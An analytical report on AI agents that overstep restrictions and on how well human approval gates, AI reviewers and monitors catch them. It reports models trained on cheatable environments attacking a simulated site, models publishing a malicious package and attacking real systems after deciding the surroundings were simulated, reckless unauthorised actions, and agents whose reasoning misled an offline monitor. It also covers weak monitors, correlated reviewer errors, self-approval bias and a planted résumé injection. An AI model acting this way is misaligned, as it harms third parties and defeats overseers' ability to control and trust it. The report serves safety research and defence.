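AI companies train agents on large numbers of practice tasks and reward success. If a model can earn the reward by cheating, training may teach it to treat restrictions as obstacles. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 of its real practice environments that allowed cheating. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models ever did.

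The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents, because the ordinary models received far less of it. However, in spring 2026 Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production training mix for faults including opportunities to cheat and broken tasks.

How Anthropic trained Mythos 5 may also have mattered. Anthropic trained one version with a few tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model on them only for accepting failure. It trained another version without these tasks and with a penalty for unnecessary questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. The company now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake.

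In a later experiment, Anthropic gave a partly trained Mythos 5 a broader set of such tasks. Its reasoning averaged 2.8 on a scale where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But Anthropic found no single root cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

The models were biased in how they read evidence that a system was real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was debating whether the system was real.

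Some of this gap could be reasonable. The copies had not seen the prompt that described a simulation, and a model that relies on its prompt should need strong evidence to conclude otherwise. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to everything being simulated, and each sign is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One sign raises the probability that the internet is real from 1% to only about 4%. Five independent signs raise it to 91%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than five. The signs weren't fully independent, since one elaborate simulation could explain many of them, but the model never systematically tested that explanation.

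The model's answers to questions also point to bias. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its reply as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk to real people, in 56% of cases it fell back on saying there was no risk, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. Tools that inspect the model's internal activity gave weak hints that it had doubts it didn't state, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

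**Recklessness.** Opus 4.7 said its target was a real company in 89% of its answers, so biased reading can't explain its behaviour. It also said it was authorised in 75% of its answers, but when Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It had the information it needed to stop, but almost never asked itself who had authorised it.

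### How far the rates can be trusted

The simulations may exaggerate the danger. In Anthropic's out-of-scope exercise, every model that did severe harm had correctly concluded that the situation was fake in some way. A model that harms only simulated people may be safer than the rates suggest. But the models in the real incidents mistakenly drew the same conclusion, so a company can't rely on an agent to tell a simulation from a real situation.

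Models may also behave better because they suspect a test. Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates which way this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. Mythos 5.2 has one of the lowest rates of misuse in Siren, and some of its improvement there could come from recognising a trap.

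The rates also go out of date quickly. Unjustified use in Siren fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 1.6% or less within a few releases, and 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why. A company therefore can't assume that the next model will be as good, and should repeat these tests whenever it changes models.

Rates in real use are much lower. In a September document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found none that were overtly malicious. But a long job can take hundreds of completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each completion were independent, about 5% of jobs with 500 completions would include at least one such action. The true share is probably lower, because an agent that has got around one restriction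 is likely to do it again in the same job.

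## Do human approval gates stop an agent's harmful actions?

Agents sometimes ignore instructions, so companies often require a person to approve a command before it runs, or a finished change before it is released. An approval gate prevents harm only if the person recognises a harmful request and refuses it.

### How a gate works

Anthropic describes a release gate for its coding agent, Claude Code, using the example of an insurer that releases its customer portal to development, staging and production. The gate is a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to use the release tool. The script can allow the action, block it, or prompt the person running the session to decide.

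Suppose the agent wants to release a finished change. It calls the release tool with a version number and, if it has one, the number of a change ticket. What the script does next depends on the environment:

- **Development:** it allows the release.
- **Staging:** it pauses and asks. The person sees a short message that gives the version and tells them to approve only if they own the release.
- **Production:** it looks up the ticket in the company's change system. It allows the release only if someone has approved that ticket for that exact version.

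When the script blocks a production release, the agent receives the reason for the block and instructions for getting approval, which it can pass on to the engineer. The engineer then opens a ticket and waits for the release manager, who may know little about the change beyond what is in the ticket.

Claude Code refuses an action if nobody is there to answer the approval request. A production release stays blocked until it has approval, and the insurer's settings also block it if the script crashes or times out. Blocking by default is safe, but one absent approver can hold up urgent work. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, which covers changes to agents themselves, warns that teams may bypass an approver who is away for days. It suggests approving low-risk changes automatically after a timeout and sending riskier ones to a backup approver.

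An engineer can disable a gate that is set up in the project's own files, but if the IT department puts it in centrally managed settings, the engineer's settings can't override it. The gate's script still runs on the engineer's machine, though, so an engineer who changes the conditions there can change its result. Anthropic therefore advises having the production server check the ticket too. The agent must also be unable to write to the ticket records, or it could approve its own release.

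### Approving actions and reviewing changes

Approving an agent's actions one at a time differs from reviewing a finished change. Claude Code originally required approval by default for every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). An engineer might answer dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, and each shows one step with little of the history behind it. But the action hasn't happened yet, so refusing it prevents any harm it would have caused.

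Finished changes are far fewer than individual actions, and the reviewer can read all the edited code together. Rejecting a change keeps a fault out of production but can't undo anything the agent did while writing the code. PocketOS's agent deleted the live database in the middle of a staging task, when there was no finished change to review.

### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93%.

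A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Some of those users probably just prefer a different approach, but people evidently do object when they have something substantial to judge.

People also use approval prompts less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

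Interrupting an agent may be an efficient way to catch a misunderstanding. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruption is a poor defence against fast, destructive actions such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

Many users turn off part of the approval gate. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

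Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they say. One interviewee complained that approving requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

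### Do people notice harmful requests?

To measure how well approvers detect harm, researchers have to plant harmful requests and count the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

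Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer working on their own company's database, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. Anthropic also used the result to promote an automated alternative. But the commands were obvious, and the fall from 17% to 5% fits what would happen if repeated prompts wore down attention, as routine double-checks seem to do among nurses.

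Other experiments found better detection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the approver can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file.

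Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces:

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
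| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information seems to help a good deal, though it takes longer to read. It is uncertain whether organising the information also helps. After adjustment, the unsafe-approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last interface than with the full log, but the interval extended from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The analysis was exploratory, with only 20 people per interface.

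In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven, but not all seven were harmful. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

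The detection rates may differ partly because bad requests were more common in some experiments than in others. They made up half the requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues and more than a third in Yan's, but Anthropic planted only one per session. Someone who often sees suspicious requests has reason to stay alert. Real work is more like Anthropic's experiment, since nearly all requests are harmless. The tasks and participants also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

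People do even worse when nothing prompts them to look for a problem. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people use agents that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a note hidden in a résumé manipulated an agent helping to choose a job candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed any such deception, and technical experts were sometimes more easily fooled than other participants. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check, which also seems a good design for approval prompts.

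### How people review agents' finished code

Most evidence on finished changes comes from public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing and developing code. Developers there propose a change by submitting a pull request, which others can discuss before someone merges it into the project. Several research groups have used AIDev, a collection of pull requests from 2025 that labels the ones AI agents wrote.

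*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests. Many projects review little code from anyone, so this figure alone doesn't show that developers check agents' code less than humans' code. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the humans'.

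AI tools did many of the reviews of both agent and human pull requests. Figures from Duma and colleagues imply that a person took part in reviewing 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones. But among pull requests that were reviewed, people worked without any AI involvement on only 8% of those from agents, compared with 25% of those from humans. About a quarter of human comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix something, compared with under 2% on human code.

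The reviewer was also less likely to be independent. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that a single person other than the author reviewed 4.6% of agent pull requests, compared with 18.7% of human ones. The "author" of an agent's pull request may be the engineer who told the agent to write it. That engineer didn't write the code, so their review adds a second look. But if they gave the agent a mistaken instruction, they would probably miss the resulting fault.

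Reviewers don't accept everything agents submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of agent pull requests, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that, among pull requests to fix slow software, a third party approved 35% of those from agents and 53% of those from humans. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

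Infrastructure code is the closest of these to a production change, because it defines servers, networks and databases. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that, within the same project, agents had a lower merge rate for this code than humans did. The gap was 10.4 percentage points for agents whose use the submitter disclosed and 4.0 points for undisclosed agents. The overall merge rates were 78.9% for humans, 76.3% for disclosed agents and 87.4% for undisclosed agents, but these are misleading because agents were more active in projects that merge most of what they receive.

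Comparisons of what happens after a merge have the same problem. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that developers reverted (undid) 11.5% of merged human changes within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of those from Devin, another coding agent. The rates for three other agents were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. But Codex's figure includes many projects with no human changes for comparison, so some of its apparent advantage may come from the projects it worked on.

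*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared agents and humans within the same projects. The odds that a merged change needed a fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Fixes were still fairly rare, following 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of humans' over the period studied.

Results also vary between agents in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of public projects. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits (saved sets of changes), compared with 1.6% of human commits. They reverted commits by the agent OpenHands about a third more often than human ones.

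These studies give little reason to think that reviewers approve large amounts of bad agent code. But they don't measure how many harmful changes reviewers catch, because nobody planted known faults, and a change that nobody fixed or reverted may still contain a fault. Most of the data are from 2025, and today's agents are much more capable.

Human reviewers can also dismiss a problem that an automated check has already found. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that this had happened with the practice environments it uses to train models. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and a person decided whether each warning was right. In some cases, reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

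Anthropic does not say how many warnings reviewers wrongly dismissed, so their error rate is unknown. It reports that it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that problems were arising faster than it could fix them. A growing queue gives reviewers a reason to dismiss doubtful warnings, though Anthropic does not say this caused the wrong dismissals. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

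### Would fewer prompts work better?

Frequent approval prompts take time and become routine, and people who tire of them may turn them off. There are three main proposals for asking less often.

A company can require approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do great damage. This might eliminate nearly all approval requests. When Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions by agents using its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. AWS recommends a similar approach for changes to the agents themselves. Minor changes need only automated tests, medium-risk changes also need a colleague's review, and high-risk changes, such as giving an agent more autonomy, need approval from a technical lead and a business owner.

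But somebody has to identify the serious actions correctly. Claude judged each action in isolation, so it could have missed harm that builds up over several steps, as with the invoices. Whether a deletion can be undone depends on the backups, which the agent may not know about.

It's unclear whether people pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. Some of Yan's participants chose in advance whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They got about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of out-of-scope actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who approved everything individually.

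People who set their own approval rules mostly chose to be asked, then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who saw every action. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected already. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, in which case reducing the number would help little. In Anthropic's experiment, where fatigue seems to have been a factor, testers already missed 83% of dangerous commands early in the session, so reducing fatigue alone would leave most of the problem.

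An agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable in reach doesn't need permission for each command. Anthropic regards sandboxing as safe but laborious, because engineers have to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Anthropic reported in an October 2025 engineering post that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This supports the claim that a sandbox makes most prompts unnecessary, but it doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

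People seem to rely on sandboxes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled environment. Relying on a sandbox is sensible if it is secure, but Anthropic and OpenAI both believed their test environments were isolated when they weren't. A sandbox also can't replace the approval gate on a production release, because the release is meant to change something outside the sandbox.

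**Automatic review.** In Claude Code, Anthropic's auto mode has software decide most requests. The agent can read files and edit code within the project without a check. Another AI model judges riskier actions, such as running commands, and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers.

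In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a human check behind the classifier would have added very little. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

Real mistakes by agents may be harder to recognise. In Anthropic's earlier published results, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

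Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Yan tested a related design in which an AI model handled routine actions and passed ten of the 18 actions to the user for approval, including all seven that were out of scope. Participants blocked 54% of those seven, no better than the 60% blocked by people who were asked to review every action.

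Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production, and its sample settings for a regulated company turn auto mode off. Both are hard to reconcile with a human detection rate of 13.6%, unless a release manager who considers a few changes with full information catches many more harmful actions than a tester clicking through prompts. That seems likely given the results from Hossain and colleagues, but nobody has measured it on real releases.

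### An example of review load

Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions each working day, and one of them is harmful. Over 100 days, there are 100 harmful actions. The time that people spend on approvals and the number of harmful actions they miss are

review time = actions × share gated × seconds per decision

harmful actions missed = harmful actions × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a person for approval. The table compares a broad gate, a narrow gate for serious actions, and a narrow gate that gives the approver fuller information.

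| | Broad gate | Narrow gate | Narrow gate, fuller information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption:** share of actions gated | 20% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| **Assumption:** coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| **Assumption:** seconds per decision | 8 | 16 | 35 |
| **Assumption:** detection rate | 5% | 17% | 70% |
| Decisions per day | 2,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Review time per day | 4.4 hours | 21 minutes | 47 minutes |
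| Harmful actions missed in 100 days | 95 | 86 | 44 |

The decision times are close to those in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. The two lower detection rates come from Anthropic's testers. The 70% comes from the two most informative interfaces that Hossain and colleagues tested, and the 0.8% comes from Anthropic's estimate of irreversible actions. The numbers of actions and harmful actions, the coverage and the broad gate's 20% are invented for illustration.

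On these assumptions, the broad gate takes nearly six times as long as the narrow gate with fuller information and misses more than twice as many harmful actions. But approvers with fuller information would turn down about 11 legitimate requests a day if they refused them as often as people did with the most informative interface.

The 70% detection rate is the most doubtful assumption. It comes from an experiment in which half the requests were unsafe, whereas here only one gated request in 100 is harmful. If detection fell to 17%, the extra information would bring no benefit and people would miss 86 harmful actions. Coverage matters as much, because if only half of the harmful actions reached the gate, even a perfect approver would never see the other 50.

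A company can estimate its own detection rate by planting fake dangerous requests, as Anthropic did. It can estimate coverage by counting how many of its past accidents and near misses would have reached the gate.

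## Can one AI agent act as the check on another?

Having a second AI agent check the first separates duties only if the first can't act without the second's approval, and it prevents harm only if the second notices mistakes that the first makes. One reason to use an AI as the checker is that Anthropic's AI classifier caught many more dangerous commands than its paid testers did.

### Required agents and duplicate agents

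Suppose the retailer adds a second agent to the job of merging duplicate customers. If production accepts the merging program only after the second agent approves it, neither agent can change the live database alone. If the retailer instead gives the second agent the same credentials as the first to speed up the work, either agent can wreck the database alone, so the retailer is less safe than it was with one agent.

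A rule that no agent may approve its own request still lets two agents approve each other's, if both can make and approve requests. Every change will then have two names in the log, as history-based separation requires, even if one agent started the other and both run on the same model. A human colleague might refuse a bad request or report it, but it isn't clear that a second copy of a model would do either. OpenAI's agents cooperated even though they were supposed to work separately.

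### Measuring who has to take part

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, propose a way to tell required agents from duplicates. They start with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of credentials, regardless of which tool or command produces them. For each outcome, they look for groups of people, agents or AI reviewers that can bring it about together, but not if any one member is missing.

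Suppose three banks may each need to compensate a client. At the first, the case handler has no access to payments, so no group can pay the client. At the second, the case handler can pay directly, so the smallest group that can pay has one member. At the third, the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer has to approve it, so the smallest group has two.

Two measures describe the whole system:

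coverage = possible outcomes ÷ all outcomes on the list

separation = total size of the smallest groups ÷ possible outcomes

Giving the case handler access to payments raises coverage. Adding the reviewer leaves coverage the same but raises separation.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a list of 599 outcomes, covering files, networks, user accounts, databases, software releases and business records. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex is set to ask the user for approval, 597 of them are possible. The agent can bring about 318 alone, and the other 279 also need the user. The average is therefore

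(318 + 2 × 279) ÷ 597 = 1.467

So even in a mode named after approval, the agent can bring about more than half of the outcomes without any.

Another measure scores each participant by how many others it needs to bring about an outcome. The score is 1 if it needs none, 1/2 if it needs one, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. The Codex agent averages (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599 = 0.764. If it starts another agent, the new one inherits its permissions and also scores 0.764. The original agent's score stays the same, which shows that the new agent is a duplicate. A required reviewer would lower the original agent's score, because the agent would need help more often.

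### What 13 configurations allow

Chen and colleagues compared 13 configurations of the coding agents Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. The table combines configurations with identical results.

| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Need one participant | Need two | Need three | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, approval by user or by AI reviewer | 597 | 318 | 279 | 0 | 1.467 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
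| OpenCode, build or plan | 537 | 537 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, default | 552 | 79 | 473 | 0 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, default with model review | 552 | 11 | 68 | 473 | 2.837 |
| Gemini, auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 382 | 0 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 159 | 382 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, "yolo" | 552 | 545 | 7 | 0 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, "yolo" with model review | 552 | 11 | 534 | 7 | 1.993 |
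| Gemini, plan | 76 | 69 | 7 | 0 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, plan with model review | 76 | 11 | 58 | 7 | 1.947 |

Codex's full-access mode makes only two more outcomes possible. Its main effect is to remove the reviewer, so the agent can do everything alone.

OpenCode's planning mode blocks the usual tool for editing files, but the agent can still produce every outcome alone that it can in build mode. OpenCode's helper agents can also produce all 537 outcomes alone, even Explore, whose job is to look through code. Gemini's planning mode does restrict the agent, because it removes the command line and leaves only 76 outcomes possible.

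Gemini's model review comes closest to using a second agent to separate duties. It requires an AI reviewer's approval for all but 11 of the possible outcomes, without making any outcome impossible. With model review on in the default mode, 473 outcomes need the agent, the user and the reviewer.

Codex can also replace the user with an AI reviewer called Guardian, which leaves Codex's coverage and separation unchanged. But Guardian can cause 134 of the outcomes by itself, 104 of which only involve reading. A reviewer that can act by itself also needs controls.

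These results apply to the versions that Chen and colleagues examined, and if they missed a route to an outcome, fewer participants might be needed to reach it. The averages also weight all outcomes equally, so they don't show how much damage an agent could do alone. Most importantly, the researchers supplied the approval decisions themselves, so a reviewer who approves everything counts as much as a careful one. A company therefore can't use the measures to judge whether its required reviewer is any good.

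### How well models review code

Recent tests of AI reviewers are mostly discouraging. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from earlier ones, and checked the results with hidden tests. Each model then reviewed 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them.

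The reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. No model's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong code than for correct code.

These figures fit the formula for a second check. Claude Opus 5.5, the best author, got 16% of its requests wrong. With a lenient reviewer, the share of requests that are wrong and get through is between

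0.16 × 0.77 = 12.3% and 0.16 × 0.95 = 15.2%

Review would therefore remove at most about a quarter of the faults, assuming reviewers miss Opus 5.5's faults as often as they miss the ten authors' faults overall. A strict reviewer would catch more. But Opus 5.5 got 84 of every 100 requests right, and the strict reviewer would also reject 34 to 49 of those 84.

A check that doesn't rely on another model's judgement worked better. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents that a request had failed the hidden tests and allowed one repair attempt, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. Randomly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered that share by at most two percentage points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain. The strict reviewers' false rejection rates are close to that higher rate.

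Reviewers do much better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent with permission to run code accepted none of 157 faulty programs, but rejected 18% of 143 correct ones. Running the code doesn't explain this, because although the agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews, in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own version and ran only that. The programs came from HumanEval, an old set of small exercises, where faults are much easier to find than in a change to a large project.

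A reviewer that can rewrite code may also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review and correct the solutions without running them.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
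| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

The reviewer's ability seems to matter more here than whether it is a different model from the author. Opus 4.7 substantially improved GPT-5.5's work, but the result was no better than what Opus 4.7 produced alone. A reviewer that rewrites a change also becomes its author, so nobody has checked the final version. Separation of duties works better when the reviewer can reject a change but leaves the repair to the author.

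### Shared errors

AI models also tend to get the same cases wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose. The models were wrong 32.5% of the time on average, and the mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391.

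With these numbers, the second-check formula gives the share of questions that both an author and a reviewer would get wrong:

0.325² + 0.391 × 0.325 × 0.675 = 19.1%

If the models' errors were independent, the figure would be 10.6%. A second model would therefore catch about two-fifths of the first model's errors instead of two-thirds. The real share caught may be somewhat higher, because there were three possible answers, and two models that chose different wrong answers would disagree, which would alert someone.

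Adding more reviewers helps very little. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. For Kohli's nine models, this comes to 2.18, and at that correlation no number of additional models could raise it above 2.6. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best model alone.

The same problem appears in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right less often (84.3%) than the best single model (90.5%). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

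Some of these models are now old, but better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models with shared characteristics. None of these tests involved approving an agent's actions, so errors in that task could be more or less correlated.

Using a different model as a reviewer can still be worthwhile. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than two-fifths undetected. The mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather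 than from using two different models. The study was also small, and its single author excluded one set of Claude's reviews because its origin was uncertain.

### Models that review their own work

Many coding agents review their own changes before submitting them. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that they tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as something they had just done than when a user presented it in a new conversation.

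In one test, models reviewed code that was insecure because its author had followed harmful instructions hidden in the project's files. They were five times as likely to approve such code when it was presented as their own. In another test, models rated how likely their code was to be correct. When they did so in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working piece of code got a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. When they gave the rating in the same reply as the code, this fell to 89%.

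Neither telling a model that it had written the code nor giving it more time to reason had much effect. The bias was weak or absent when the code came from someone else. A company that tests its reviewer on stored examples may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own work.

Starting a new session for each review takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it may not help much. In Song's experiment, reviews in a new session scored only slightly higher than reviews in the session that had produced the work, and the difference was not significant.

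A new conversation also wouldn't prevent deliberate collusion. Khullar and colleagues mention earlier work on whether a model might knowingly approve the actions of another copy of itself. They think the bias they measured probably has a different cause, but both lead to a harmful action being approved.

### Monitors that believe the agent

A separate model can also be misled by what an agent writes. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught three of the incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems. One of these monitors works offline, using Claude Opus 4.8 to read the records after the actions have happened. It looks mainly for sabotage, but also for unusually reckless behaviour.

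The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the run where the model published a malicious package, so it would probably have missed the incident. The monitor treated the actions as permitted because Mythos 5 claimed that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

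However, a monitor sometimes does better when it can see the reasoning. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning, not because of anything in the commands or their results.

| Check | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Offline monitor** | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% flagged | Flagged after the model wrote about the harm |
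| **Auto mode's classifier** | 66% of actions blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| **Classifiers for hacking** | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% flagged | Over 40% flagged |

Anthropic's new live monitors also caught the behaviour. The classifiers for hacking would have ended all three runs, but they flag so much that Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests. Auto mode's classifier may have let the research model continue because its instructions were not to block normal activity in such tests.

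These results suggest running one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't, and investigating whenever either raises an alarm. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms this would cause. The agent can also act without an offline monitor, so the monitor isn't a required participant in Chen and colleagues' sense. It can shorten an incident but can't prevent the first harmful action.

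### A design that separates writing from running

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes software from Amazon for running agents under divided duties. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and used Lean to prove properties of the code that enforces the agents' limits.

One of its patterns divides a job between an agent that writes code and an agent that runs it:

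1. The writer edits the code but has no permission to run the result.
2. A gate approves one exact version by recording its hash, a short fingerprint of the file. Any later edit changes the hash, which cancels the approval.
3. The runner can run only the approved version. It can't alter it, and it can write only to a new, disposable folder.

At the retailer, one agent could write the merging program and another could run it. If hidden instructions in a web page led the first agent to add a harmful line, that line would have no effect until the program passed the gate. The gate can be a person, the agent that started the other two, or an AI reviewer, depending on the job. L3M's AI reviewer has no tools, so unlike Codex's Guardian, it can't take any action itself.

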